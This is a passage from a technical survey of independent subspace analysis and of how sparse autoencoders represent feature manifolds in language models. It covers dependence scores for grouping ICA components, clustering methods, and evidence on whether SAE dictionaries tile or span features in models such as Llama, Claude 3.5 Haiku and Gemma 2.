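| K largest | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The second and third rows explain nearly the same share of the variance, but the SAE without a penalty has about nine times as many unstable atoms. This difference is expected if the penalty fixes axes that the other design leaves undetermined, and the increase with K is also consistent with that explanation. It remains a hypothesis because the experiment didn't examine rotations inside individual groups. If it is right, the stability of the penalized SAEs comes partly from their cost function, and a stable atom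 isn't necessarily meaningful.

*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the instability to the separate weights of encoder and decoder, which add rotational freedom during training. Tying each encoder row to its decoder column made the atoms more consistent between seeds. This rotational freedom is different from a change of axes inside a feature's subspace, and the improvement doesn't show which of the two mattered.

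High agreement between training runs can also come from the setup of an experiment. Archetypal SAEs, which build their atoms from averages of data points, seemed unusually stable in a comparison where, as *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) pointed out, the runs shared the same initial decoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable atom comes from a choice of axes in a shared subspace. Bhalla and colleagues proposed that curved features cause instability, but this has not been tested on these atoms either, and spelling fragments are not obvious examples of such features. A direct test would group the atoms of each run separately, match the groups between runs, and compare the principal angles between matched groups with those between random groups of the same size.

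## Finding the groups from dependence between components

ICA does not identify which of the components it returns belong together. If ICA worked, components from different groups are independent, so two dependent components must come from the same group. Most grouping programs therefore score the dependence between each pair of components, use the scores as link strengths in a graph, and look for clusters. A careful user then checks that the clusters are independent of each other.

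Ordinary correlation cannot be used to group the components, because whitening sets all correlations to zero and ICA then only rotates the data. Any two components therefore remain uncorrelated, whether or not they share a group.

### Scores for a pair of components

The simplest replacement is the correlation of squares. For components of mean zero and variance one it is

(E[yᵢ²yⱼ²] − 1) / √((E[yᵢ⁴] − 1)(E[yⱼ⁴] − 1)).

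On the circle, where the two squares always add up to 2, the score is −1.

Many real signals have a positive score instead. Suppose y₁ = r g₁ and y₂ = r g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are independent Gaussians of unit variance and r is a shared random scale with E[r²] = 1. The numerator of the score is E[r⁴] − 1, the variance of r², which is positive whenever the scale varies. The denominator is 3E[r⁴] − 1. If r² is either 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.16, and no choice of r can raise it above 1/3. This pair and the two coordinates of the circle are both groups, but a program that joined only components with positive scores would split the circle. The program should therefore use the absolute value of the score.

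Even the absolute value can miss a group. If half of the points are at the origin and the other half are spread evenly on a circle of radius 2, both coordinates have variance 1 and E[s₁²s₂²] = 1, so the score is zero. The coordinates are still dependent, because s₂ must be 0 when s₁ = 2.

Other functions can detect dependence that squares miss. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, add the absolute values of two correlations, one between cos(yᵢ) and cos(yⱼ) and the other between cos(2yᵢ) and cos(2yⱼ). For the circle with the extra points at its center, these correlations are 0.10 and 0.62, which clearly links the two components, but any short list of functions misses some kinds of dependence.

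Mutual information has no such gaps for pairs, since it is zero only when the two variables are independent. The difficulty is estimating it. Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information*, use nearest neighbors. For each of N points, their program finds the smallest rectangle around it that contains its k nearest neighbors. It then counts how many points lie within the rectangle's width, whatever their height (n_x), and how many lie within its height, whatever their position sideways (n_y). The estimate is

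ψ(k) − 1/k + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x) + ψ(n_y)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. If the variables are independent, the rectangle should contain about n_x n_y / N points, and the terms cancel. Dependence crowds more points into it. In tests by Stögbauer and colleagues, the estimate had no visible bias for independent variables, which is convenient here because most pairs should be independent. A larger k reduces random error but increases the systematic error for dependent pairs.

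Another family of estimators measures the length of a graph. Connect N points in d dimensions by the shortest possible tree, or connect each point to its nearest neighbors. The links are short where the points are dense. Raise every length to the power d(1 − α), add them up and divide by N^α, and for large N the result approaches a constant times ∫ f^α. This gives the Rényi entropy,

H_α = log(∫ f^α) / (1 − α),

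which approaches the ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (2010) applies the idea to ICA components with α = 0.99 and three neighbors per point, and chooses the grouping with the most estimated dependence inside the groups.

Kernel measures search for the most revealing functions instead of fixing them in advance. The approach comes from Bach and Jordan (2002), in *Kernel Independent Component Analysis*. One version takes the largest value, over all functions g and h in a flexible family, of

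cov[g(u), h(v)] / √((var g(u) + κ‖g‖²)(var h(v) + κ‖h‖²)).

The terms with κ penalize functions that vary too sharply. Without them, g and h could reach a correlation of one on any finite sample, even between independent variables. A second version, the kernel generalized variance, maps the variables to many nonlinear features and applies the formula for the mutual information of Gaussians to them.

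Szabó and colleagues let u and v be whole groups instead of single components. In their tests on letter shapes, the generalized variance was up to four times as accurate as the cosines, with the largest advantage at around 500 samples. But a kernel matrix has a row and a column for every sample, and they tested the generalized variance with at most 5,000 samples, compared with 100,000 for the cosines.

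### From scores to clusters

Suppose that five components have these pairwise mutual informations:

```
       1      2      3      4      5
1      –     0.30   0.25   0.02   0.01
2     0.30    –     0.04   0.03   0.02
3     0.25   0.04    –     0.02   0.01
4     0.02   0.03   0.02    –     0.20
5     0.01   0.02   0.01   0.20    –
```

A threshold of 0.1 leaves three links, 1–2, 1–3 and 4–5. Following chains of links gives the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. Components 2 and 3 are in the same group because both depend on 1. The procedure of Szabó and Lőrincz instead picks a component and collects only those directly linked to it. It finds the whole first group if it starts from 1, but misses 3 if it starts from 2.

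Spectral clustering uses the strengths of the links without a threshold. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* applies a variant of it called Ncut to kernel estimates of the mutual information. For a division into A and B, let cut(A, B) be the sum of all scores between them, and let vol(A) be the sum, over the members of A, of all their scores with other components. Ncut looks for the division with the smallest

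cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B).

For {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} this is 0.30. Splitting off component 5 alone gives 1.15. A component on its own always contributes at least 1, because all of its links are cut, so the criterion is biased against single sources. (The ten hidden groups in that paper's main test all had at least two dimensions.)

An exact search over all divisions is slow, so programs use eigenvectors. Let S be the matrix of scores and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. If there were no links between groups, the matrix I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2) would have one eigenvalue of zero for each group, and their eigenvectors would show which components belong to each group. Weak links raise all but one of these eigenvalues slightly. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, about 0.3, 1.1, 1.8 and 1.8, and the jump from 0.3 to 1.1 suggests two groups.

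Bach and Jordan (2003), in *Beyond Independent Components*, describe the dependence with a forest, which is a graph without loops that may consist of several separate trees. Each tree is a group. Their cost for a set of axes W and a forest T is

J(W, T) = I(y₁, …, yₙ) − [sum of I(yᵢ, yⱼ) over the links in T].

For given axes, the best forest has the largest total score, and it can be built by repeatedly adding the strongest link that doesn't close a loop. A penalty on the number of links stops this before everything is connected. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 per link gives a forest with the links 1–2, 1–3 and 4–5. A constant penalty per link gives the same groups as linking every pair that scores above that value and grouping components connected by a chain of links, so the forest by itself doesn't improve the grouping. Its advantage is that Bach and Jordan can also adjust the axes to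 fit it.

Greedy swaps and the cross-entropy method compare complete groupings by an estimate of the dependence between groups, so they don't need a graph. The cross-entropy method, which Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz applied to the problem in 2006, draws many groupings from a probability distribution, keeps the best few percent, changes the probabilities to make similar groupings more likely, and repeats. This takes more computation, but a bad starting point affects the result less.

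### How many groups, and how large

When the group sizes are unknown, maximizing the dependence inside groups would always put every component into one group, since that group contains all the dependence. Every method therefore needs a rule for when to stop merging, such as the threshold, the jump in the eigenvalues, the penalty per link or the description length in *Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings*.

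Stögbauer and colleagues instead build a complete hierarchy and let the user choose the level. Each merger moves some of the total dependence from between groups to within them, so one can draw the hierarchy as a tree where the height of each branching point is the dependence within the merged cluster. They applied this to a five-second recording from eight electrodes on a pregnant woman. They added two delayed copies of each channel, and ICA returned 24 components. The tree had two large clusters, one for the mother's heart and one for the child's, and a few small clusters that they regarded as noise. For each heart, they set all components outside its cluster to zero and transformed back, which gave nearly clean traces of its heartbeat.

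They also describe a simpler procedure, in which they link every pair of components whose score is above a threshold and put components connected by a chain of links in the same cluster. They then estimate the joint mutual information between the clusters, and accept the grouping only if this is also small.

Another test shows how well the data determine the axes. It rotates two components in their plane and compares their average mutual information over all angles with the minimum. Stögbauer and colleagues applied it to a mixture of seven signals: a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, two voices, uniform noise and two Gaussian noises. The sine and the cosine form a circle, like s₁ and s₂.

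| Pair of components | Mutual information | Change under rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Two voices | near zero | large |
| Two Gaussian noises | near zero | near zero |
| Sine and cosine | large | near zero |

The voices are separate sources with definite axes. The Gaussian noises are independent, but their axes are arbitrary. The sine and cosine belong to one group, and the axes in their plane are also arbitrary. A group with preferred axes, such as the five points of the plus sign, would have large values in both columns.

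### The 2007 grouping experiments

Szabó and Lőrincz tested their threshold procedure on three sets of artificial sources, without giving it the group sizes. Two sets were the six shapes and the ten portraits from the experiments with echoes, and the third was the letters A to J. The shapes have 18 coordinates in total, and the other two sets have 20 each. They mixed each set with a random orthogonal matrix, drew between 1,000 and 20,000 samples, ran FastICA, and scored the pairs with the two cosines. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

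Their error measure is the Amari index. For M groups, let g_ij be the sum of the absolute values in the block of WA that connects the estimated group i with the true group j. The index is

(1 / 2M(M − 1)) × [Σᵢ (Σⱼ g_ij / maxⱼ g_ij − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ g_ij / maxᵢ g_ij − 1)].

If every wrong block has a fraction q of the right block's weight, the index is q. With 20,000 samples, the index averaged 0.5% for the shapes and 0.75% for both the portraits and the letters. In a set of ten pairs, swapping two coordinates between groups gives an index of about 2%, so most runs can't have contained such a mistake.

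However, these errors are for a well-chosen threshold. Szabó and Lőrincz tried 200 thresholds on every data set and used the true mixing matrix to pick the best ones. With 20,000 samples, the highest good threshold was on average 4.5 times the lowest for the shapes, 5.1 times for the portraits and only 2.1 times for the letters. A user who doesn't know the mixing matrix has to find a threshold in this range some other way. Szabó and Lőrincz also don't explain how the index, which assumes blocks of the true size, applies to a grouping with the wrong sizes.

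The companion work on unknown dimensions, which has ten hidden groups in 30 dimensions, uses Ncut instead of a threshold. It gives no error value, so it's unclear how much this helped. Szabó and colleagues do consider clustering more robust, because thresholding is sensitive to the choice of threshold, and a good one is hard to choose.

### Links that arise by chance

Even when two components are independent, the sample correlation between functions of them is rarely exactly zero. It varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1/√T for T samples, which is 0.032 for 1,000 samples and 0.007 for 20,000. With ten dependent pairs of coordinates, the 180 links between coordinates in different pairs should be absent, and the largest of 180 chance correlations is typically about three standard deviations from zero. A threshold for a single correlation should therefore be above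 roughly 0.09 with 1,000 samples and 0.02 with 20,000. For the 28,680 pairs among 240 components, the largest chance correlation is a little over four standard deviations from zero.

The threshold can be no higher than the strength of the weakest true link, and this limit doesn't fall as the sample grows. The range of usable thresholds should therefore widen with more data, as Szabó and Lőrincz observed.

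False links do more damage than missing ones if the program follows chains. A single false link merges two whole groups, while a missing link inside a group of three does no harm if the other two remain. One can estimate the chance level from the data by shuffling the time order of every component separately, which destroys all dependence between them, and recording the largest score that remains. (If the signals have memory, shifting each one by a random amount is better, since shuffling would also destroy the memory.)

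### Dependence that no pair reveals

A more serious problem remains even with unlimited data. Let a and b be independent random signs, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let c = ab. The four equally likely outcomes are

```
 a    b    c
 1    1    1
 1   −1   −1
−1    1   −1
−1   −1    1
```

Any two of the columns contain each combination of signs exactly once, so every pair is independent. But two of the signs always determine the third. The entropies of the three signs add up to 3 bits, while their joint entropy is 2 bits, so their mutual information is 1 bit. This is the tetrahedron source again, with signs in place of zeros and ones.

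Every pairwise score is zero here, however well one estimates it, so a graph built from these scores has no links and the program reports three single sources. If the data came from independent single sources, pairwise independence would be enough to justify that conclusion. The companion work cites the Darmois–Skitovich theorem for this, and warns that pairwise independence isn't enough for ISA.

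The choice of axes can also hide the dependence. If a and b are rotated by 45 degrees, to (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, one of the two new components is always zero and c determines which, so every pair has positive mutual information. But an ICA program based on kurtosis selects the original axes, on which pairwise mutual information does not reveal the dependence.

Measures of dependence among three or more variables can find the group. The average of abc is 1, while it would be 0 for independent signs, so one could compute this average for every triple of components. With 30 components there are 4,060 triples, compared with 435 pairs, and with 240 components there are about 2.3 million triples. Testing triples would still miss a group of four variables in which any three are independent. The final check of Stögbauer and colleagues would also detect the dependence, because the joint mutual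 information of the three supposed sources is far from zero, but it doesn't identify which components to merge.

Szabó and colleagues reached an error (Amari index) of only 0.0017% on two such triples, using kernel measures that treat each group as one vector. With the cosines, the index was more than 15,000 times as large, or above 25%. For comparison, most wrong ways to divide six coordinates into two triples score about 50%. In a harder version, each source had three independent variables with the values 0, 1 and 2, and a fourth equal to their sum modulo 3. The index was 0.16% with the kernel measures and more than 500 times as large with the cosines.

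Even with a good measure of dependence, a greedy search can fail to find the right grouping. With two triples, any wrong grouping is one exchange away from the right one, so greedy search succeeds. With three triples, it can get stuck. If each estimated group contains one sign from every triple, no single exchange can bring a whole triple together, so the dependence between the groups stays at 3 bits after any exchange and the search stops. Of the 280 ways to divide nine coordinates into three triples, 28 contain at least one complete true triple and have lower dependence between groups, so a method that samples groupings, such as cross-entropy, would soon find one.

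How often real data contain such groups is unknown. According to the companion work, methods based on pairs work well in many practical cases. They can detect sources with a shared random scale, because any two coordinates of such a source depend on each other. But even in less extreme cases, the sum of all pairwise scores is a poor substitute for the joint mutual information. Stögbauer and colleagues found that the sum sometimes rises when the joint mutual information falls.

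### Errors from the first step

If ICA returns slightly wrong axes, components from different groups become dependent. Tilt two independent components y₁ and y₂ by an angle φ in their plane. The covariance of their squares, which was zero, becomes

¼ sin²(2φ) × [κ(y₁) + κ(y₂)],

where κ is the kurtosis. For the circle's coordinate s₁ and the uniform source u, this gives a correlation of squares of −0.03 at 5 degrees and −0.11 at 10 degrees.

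Random errors in the axes are mostly harmless to this score. They shrink like 1/√T, and the false dependence they cause grows with the square of the angle, so it shrinks like 1/T, faster than the chance level. A systematic tilt, as in the five-channel mixture that ICA gets wrong, doesn't shrink. With enough data, the false dependence it causes exceeds any sensible threshold, so more samples make the final answer worse because the program merges groups that better axes would have kept apart. *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* lists how noise and the distance between subspaces affect the stability of the result among the open problems of ISA.

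Bach and Jordan's method can correct such errors because it goes back to the axes. It starts as ordinary ICA, with no links, and gradually allows more of them. After each change to the forest, it adjusts W to reduce J(W, T), so dependence along the links no longer counts against a set of axes. In *Analyse en Composantes Indépendantes et Réseaux Bayésiens*, a short paper in French, they compared it with two ICA programs on simulated groups. The error is zero for perfect axes and can be as large as the number of components:

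| Components | JADE | FastICA | Forest method with kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The error measure uses the true groups, so the ICA programs' errors arose in estimating the axes, before any grouping. Bach and Jordan conclude that ICA isn't sufficient even for simple groups. Szabó and Lőrincz's errors of less than 1% suggest otherwise, but the two measures aren't comparable, and the French paper leaves the description of its sources to another publication. So it is unclear whether ICA's axes were systematically tilted in these simulations or the samples were too small.

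## Whether sparse dictionaries span a feature or tile it

When ICA separates the groups, it gives each group as many axes as the group has dimensions, so a circle gets two. A flat SAE has no such constraint. It can represent a circle with four atoms or four hundred, and grouping four atoms is a different task from grouping four hundred. Whether an SAE can replace ICA in the first step depends partly on what training does with the extra atoms.

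Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of a few points, each from a different feature manifold. One number is enough to give a position on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, and the dimension k of this surrounding subspace is what matters for a dictionary. By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold with precision ε if there is a fixed set S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε  (summing over the latents i in S)

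for every point x of the manifold. Here zᵢ(x) is the value of latent i and dᵢ is its atom. This is spanning: the same few atoms are enough everywhere, and only their coefficients change along the manifold.

In tiling, each atom responds to one stretch of the manifold. The number of atoms depends on the manifold's size and the fineness of the tiles, and can be far larger than k. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point and the active sets of neighboring regions overlap, but no set of about k atoms accounts for the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues count dilution as a second form of tiling and call the first form "shattering". Spanning, tiling and dilution can all give the same reconstruction error, so a low error doesn't show which one has occurred.

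Taken literally, the definition is too strict for most SAEs. For a circle centered at the origin, k is 2, but nonnegative latents need more than two atoms. A cross has four atoms, one for each direction along each axis. It is as close to a pair of axes as a nonnegative code can come, but it fails the definition because any two of its atoms explain exactly half of the variance. It seems fairer to count the cross as spanning and to allow up to 2k latents.

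### The cost of a circle

How much an SAE gains from tiling can be worked out by hand for a circle of radius one. Place n atoms of length one evenly around it, so that neighbors are an angle δ = 2π/n apart. The cheapest exact code for a point uses the two atoms on either side of it. If the point is at an angle φ from the first of them, the coefficients are sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and sin φ/sin δ, and they add up to

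cos(φ − δ/2) / cos(δ/2).

This is 1 when the point coincides with an atom and largest halfway between two atoms. Its average over all points is

tan(π/n) / (π/n).

No exact code can cost less than 1, because unit atoms whose coefficients add up to less than that can't reach the circle.

Limiting an SAE to one active latent at a time creates a different incentive to tile. For a point on the unit circle at angle ψ from the nearest atom, the best coefficient is cos ψ and the squared error is sin² ψ. With n evenly spaced atoms, the average error over the circle is 1/2 − sin(2π/n)/(4π/n), which falls as n grows beyond 2.

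| Atoms | Average sum of coefficients, exact code | Mean squared error, one active atom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

For large n, both the excess over 1 in the middle column and the error in the last column are close to π²/(3n²), so doubling the number of atoms removes about three-quarters of each. But the loss multiplies the middle column by λ, which is usually small. With λ = 0.1, going from four atoms to eight reduces the loss by 0.022 under the penalty and by 0.132 under the one-atom limit. A limit on active atoms forces tiling only when it is lower than the dimension of the feature, as in the bound of Dalili and Mahdavi.

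Their proof for the penalty also explains the incentive when reconstruction isn't exact. When the loss uses half the squared error and a point is well away from the axes, the best code on two perpendicular atoms shrinks each coefficient by λ to reduce the penalty. This leaves an error of λ along each axis, or 1.41λ in the diagonal direction. A new atom lowers the loss if its inner product with the remaining error is more than λ, so adding a diagonal atom lowers the loss. In d dimensions the diagonal atom's inner product with the error is √d times λ, so the incentive grows with the dimension of the feature.

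### Common features against rare ones

Tiling reduces the loss only slightly each time, but it may still lower an SAE's average loss more than learning a rare feature would. Take λ = 0.1 again, with four more atoms available. Adding them to the circle reduces the loss by 0.022 each time the circle occurs. Using them for four undiscovered features, each either absent or present with strength one, reduces the loss by 0.9 each time one of those features occurs, because a penalty of 0.1 replaces an error of 1. Tiling is the better use only if the circle is more than about 165 times as common as each rare feature. For the next sixteen atoms, which take the circle from 8 to 24, the ratio has to be about 2,900. Ratios this large may well occur in a model that represents a few concepts constantly and most hardly ever.

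In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle, using a sparsity penalty. As they added latents, the loss fell gradually and each latent became active on a shorter arc. The circle took up dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling.

They then modeled how features compete for latents. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), and a feature with n latents leaves a loss proportional to n^(−β). A large α means that frequencies drop quickly, and a small β means that tiling a feature with more latents reduces its loss slowly but keeps reducing it for a long time. The model assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that the features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so their losses add up.

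In the best allocation, one more latent would save the same amount wherever it went. The saving on feature i is proportional to i^(−(1 + α)) n_i^(−(1 + β)), so

n_i ∝ i^(−(1 + α)/(1 + β)).

If α is smaller than β, the number of discovered features, meaning those with at least one latent, grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If α is larger than β, the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary size, and the number of discovered features grows only like N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as large gives five times as many discovered features.

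A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common feature had a loss that fell slowly as latents were added, and every other feature needed just one latent. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents went to that one feature's manifold. A hand calculation using the rule of equal savings gives about the same number of features, 2.9 million for β = 0.05.

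Circles pose much less of a risk than this. Their excess loss falls like 1/n², so adding atoms soon yields negligible improvement. With λ = 0.1, a circle that is a million times as common as the rarest feature in the dictionary should get about 90 atoms. Spheres in more dimensions have much more surface to tile. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of dimension six to eight, and the loss on the higher-dimensional ones was still falling at 10,000 latents.

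### Features that vary in strength

The result changes when the points vary in distance from the origin. Michaud and colleagues also drew points with radii between 0.5 and 2, as if a concept could be present more or less strongly. The loss then stopped falling at about 2d latents for a feature of dimension d, which suggests a basis with two latents per axis, one for each direction. They found the same with JumpReLU, an activation function that sets values below a learned threshold to zero. They consider varying strength more realistic, partly because Engels and colleagues had seen it in language models. They call the early plateau probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

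They don't explain the plateau. The penalty alone can't cause it, because an exact code for a point at radius r has r times the penalty shown in the table, so eight atoms still give a lower penalty than four at every radius. A likely explanation is that the encoder can't compute these codes. It has only one linear map, one offset per latent and a ReLU, so a latent can respond to a narrow arc only if its offset acts as a threshold. Suppose that many evenly spaced latents have thresholds that make each one respond within 45 degrees of its atom at radius 1. With the same threshold, each latent responds within 69 degrees at radius 2 and never responds at radius 0.5. The reconstruction at radius 2 is also about six times as long as at radius 1, when it should be twice as long.

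Without thresholds, each latent responds to half of the circle at every radius, and the lengths come out right. But then additional atoms can't save anything. Let the encoder compute ReLU(w_j · x) for each latent and suppose that the reconstruction is exact. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, subtracting the reconstruction of −x from that of x gives

2x = Σ (w_j · x) d_j.

This holds for every x in the plane, so taking the trace of both sides gives Σ w_j · d_j = 4. The atoms have length one, so the lengths of the w_j add up to at least 4. The average of ReLU(w_j · x) over the unit circle is the length of w_j divided by π. The average penalty is therefore at least 4/π, or about 1.273, and the cross of four atoms achieves this minimum. The same argument in d dimensions makes a cross of 2d atoms optimal, which matches the plateau in the experiments. It doesn't prove that trained SAEs must stop there,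 since a mixture of different thresholds might achieve a slightly lower loss while introducing a small error.

If this explanation is right, it doesn't apply to SAEs that keep only the K largest latents. These SAEs select latents by rank, and without offsets the ranking is the same at every radius. Such an SAE could therefore still tile a feature of varying strength if K is too small for all the active dimensions. Michaud and colleagues didn't test this type of SAE.

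They also say they don't know whether real SAEs waste latents on manifolds, because nobody knows the true α or the shapes that determine β. A rough estimate of α comes from how quickly activation frequency falls from the most active latents to the least active. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, the frequency fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74 between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. They read this as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the exponent is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Both readings assume one latent per feature, which would be false if the SAEs tile features.

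### A sufficient condition for spanning

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized SAE spans a manifold under certain conditions. The manifold must lie in a k-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary must contain k atoms that together span exactly that subspace. The dictionary must also be incoherent, meaning that the absolute cosine between any two of its atoms is at most some number μ, with

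μ < 1/(2k − 1).

If the reconstruction error is then at most λ (which here is not the penalty weight), the k atoms alone reconstruct every point of the manifold to within a constant multiple of λ.

The proof idealizes the computation of the code by replacing the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly selects the atom best aligned with the unexplained part of the activation and refits all the coefficients. Under the incoherence condition, it never selects an atom from outside the set. A trained encoder computes the code in a single pass, and with an overcomplete dictionary it could reach the same low error with other atoms.

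The theorem also assumes that the right k atoms exist, so it shows how a good encoder would use a spanning set, but not that training produces one.

A more basic difficulty is that matching pursuit may use negative coefficients. For a circle, k = 2, and the theorem requires every pair of atoms in the dictionary to have an absolute cosine below 1/3. A nonnegative code within the plane needs at least three atoms, and two of any three lines there are at most 60 degrees apart, with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. In the cross, opposite atoms have an absolute cosine of 1. A dictionary that spans the whole circle with nonnegative latents in its plane therefore always violates the condition. The theorem applies more naturally to signed codes, which resemble the components of ICA.

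### Artificial manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data, where the underlying manifolds were known. They built the data from 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace and rescaled it so that all had the same average size. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus very slight noise. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million points and varied the number K of active latents from 3 to 25.

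For each manifold, they picked atoms one at a time, each time taking the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance. They then set all other latents to zero and measured how much of the manifold's contribution the SAE still reconstructed. If about k atoms were enough, the SAE had spanned the manifold.

By this measure, spanning worked best near K = 4, the true number of active manifolds. With smaller K, unrelated manifolds shared atoms. With larger K, many redundant atoms were active at each point and individual atoms became less specific.

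It is a little surprising that the best K matches the number of active manifolds. A circle takes up two dimensions and a torus in this test takes up four. If a line segment counts as one, four random manifolds take up about ten dimensions on average. With K = 4, an SAE has only one active latent per manifold, too few to give the coordinates of a point in a plane. The measure doesn't require the selected atoms to be active together, so coarse tiles may also score well. In a later analysis of which latents depended on each other, the manifolds separated most clearly at K between about 8 and 16, closer to the number of active dimensions.

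The dimensions of the 48 subspaces add up to 126, less than the 128 dimensions of the data. The subspaces are random and therefore not perpendicular, but in general they are linearly independent. ISA was designed for almost exactly this situation, except that the fixed number of active manifolds makes the groups slightly dependent. The experiment included only SAEs that keep the K largest latents. Running ICA and a grouping search on the same data would show how much of the fragmentation is due to replacing ICA with a sparse dictionary.

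### Manifolds in Llama

The researchers then studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. To obtain a manifold, they filled in a sentence with many values of a concept, such as "They are 34 years old", and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19. They did this for ages, temperatures, weekdays, years, colors and places, and used existing texts for formality, sentence length and political bias. Moving activations along several of the resulting curves changed the model's predictions smoothly, for instance from "cold" to "hot".

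They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The first used an ordinary sparsity penalty, the second used JumpReLU, and the third kept the K largest latents for each input. The fourth, BatchTopK, applied this limit to a whole batch of inputs, and the fifth, Matryoshka, trained nested dictionaries of several sizes. The main analysis included only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

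As in the artificial test, Bhalla and colleagues selected atoms one by one and measured the reconstruction. The reconstruction improved with every few atoms but leveled off only when the number of atoms was well above the dimension of each manifold, so no compact set of atoms spanned the manifold. Because many atoms were partly redundant, they conclude that current SAEs dilute feature manifolds.

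Some of the excess probably comes from the sign of the coefficients. A perfect cross of 2k nonnegative latents would also level off at twice the dimension. The published curve can't show how often this happened because it averages over manifolds and SAE types. The activity of individual latents is stronger evidence, because a latent in a cross should respond to half of the manifold. On the weekday circle, latents instead favored particular days. On the curve of years, some latents responded to a decade and others to the last digit of the year. A last-digit latent is active once every ten years, so it doesn't correspond to one stretch of the curve. The decade and last-digit latents work more like a pair of coordinates, with the SAE tiling each one separately.

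Different SAEs also divided the same manifold differently. The directions of their atoms matched poorly, but the SAEs matched well when the researchers compared only the latents' activity on a given manifold. We would expect this if the SAEs had cut the same curve into different pieces.

### Counting the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reached a more favorable result for a quantity that a model has to track precisely, the number of characters already in the current line. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and a six-dimensional subspace contains 95% of their variance. Removing this subspace strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, and changing the activation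 within the subspace changed where the model broke the line.

Their dictionary was a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its features tiled the curve. Each was active over a range of counts, with wider ranges for longer lines, and two or three were active at a time. The researchers could reconstruct the whole curve well from these ten, apart from slight kinks at the atoms.

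The atoms clearly tile the curve, but there are only ten of them in a six-dimensional subspace, where a cross would need twelve. Tiling and spanning can therefore be hard to tell apart on a strongly curved manifold. For someone who needs a small fixed set of atoms that accounts for every point, these ten are enough, whichever term is used.

Dictionaries of different sizes had features with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the runaway tiling in the model of Michaud and colleagues doesn't occur here. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count must be near zero, fixes the position of the tiles. If so, a closed circle such as the weekdays might behave differently, because it has no end.

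T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar patterns in open models, with SAE latents whose activity rises and falls over a range of positions. It also warns that automatically generated labels often miss what these latents do in counting.

### Opposite pairs and close neighbors

The clearest examples of spanning are latents that are active unusually often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that such latents tend to come in pairs whose atoms are nearly opposite, and that each pair reconstructs one direction.

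The pattern appeared in SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, both with JumpReLU and with TopK, which keeps only the K largest latents. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the number of these latents stabilizes early in training, so they are unlikely to be an accident of late training. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the pairs mathematically for an SAE that encodes a single number. The best solution has one latent if the number is usually zero, and two latents with opposite atoms if it is rarely zero. Such a pair is the cross for d = 1, and more atoms would not improve the solution. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative latent values.

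Michaud and colleagues looked for the opposite sign, atoms crowded together. In SAEs trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few atoms had a neighbor pointing in almost the same direction. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a neighbor at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they examined, the neighbor never activated on 250 million tokens. An SAE trained on the vision model Inception-v1 had many more close neighbors, though these could be duplicates.

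This test can detect only very fine tiling. Neighboring atoms spaced evenly on a circle have a cosine of at least 0.97 only when there are 26 or more of them; with a dozen atoms, the cosine is 0.87. The Gemma results are therefore evidence against thousands of latents tiling one low-dimensional manifold, but they are compatible with the moderate tiling that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

### Atoms that combine two features

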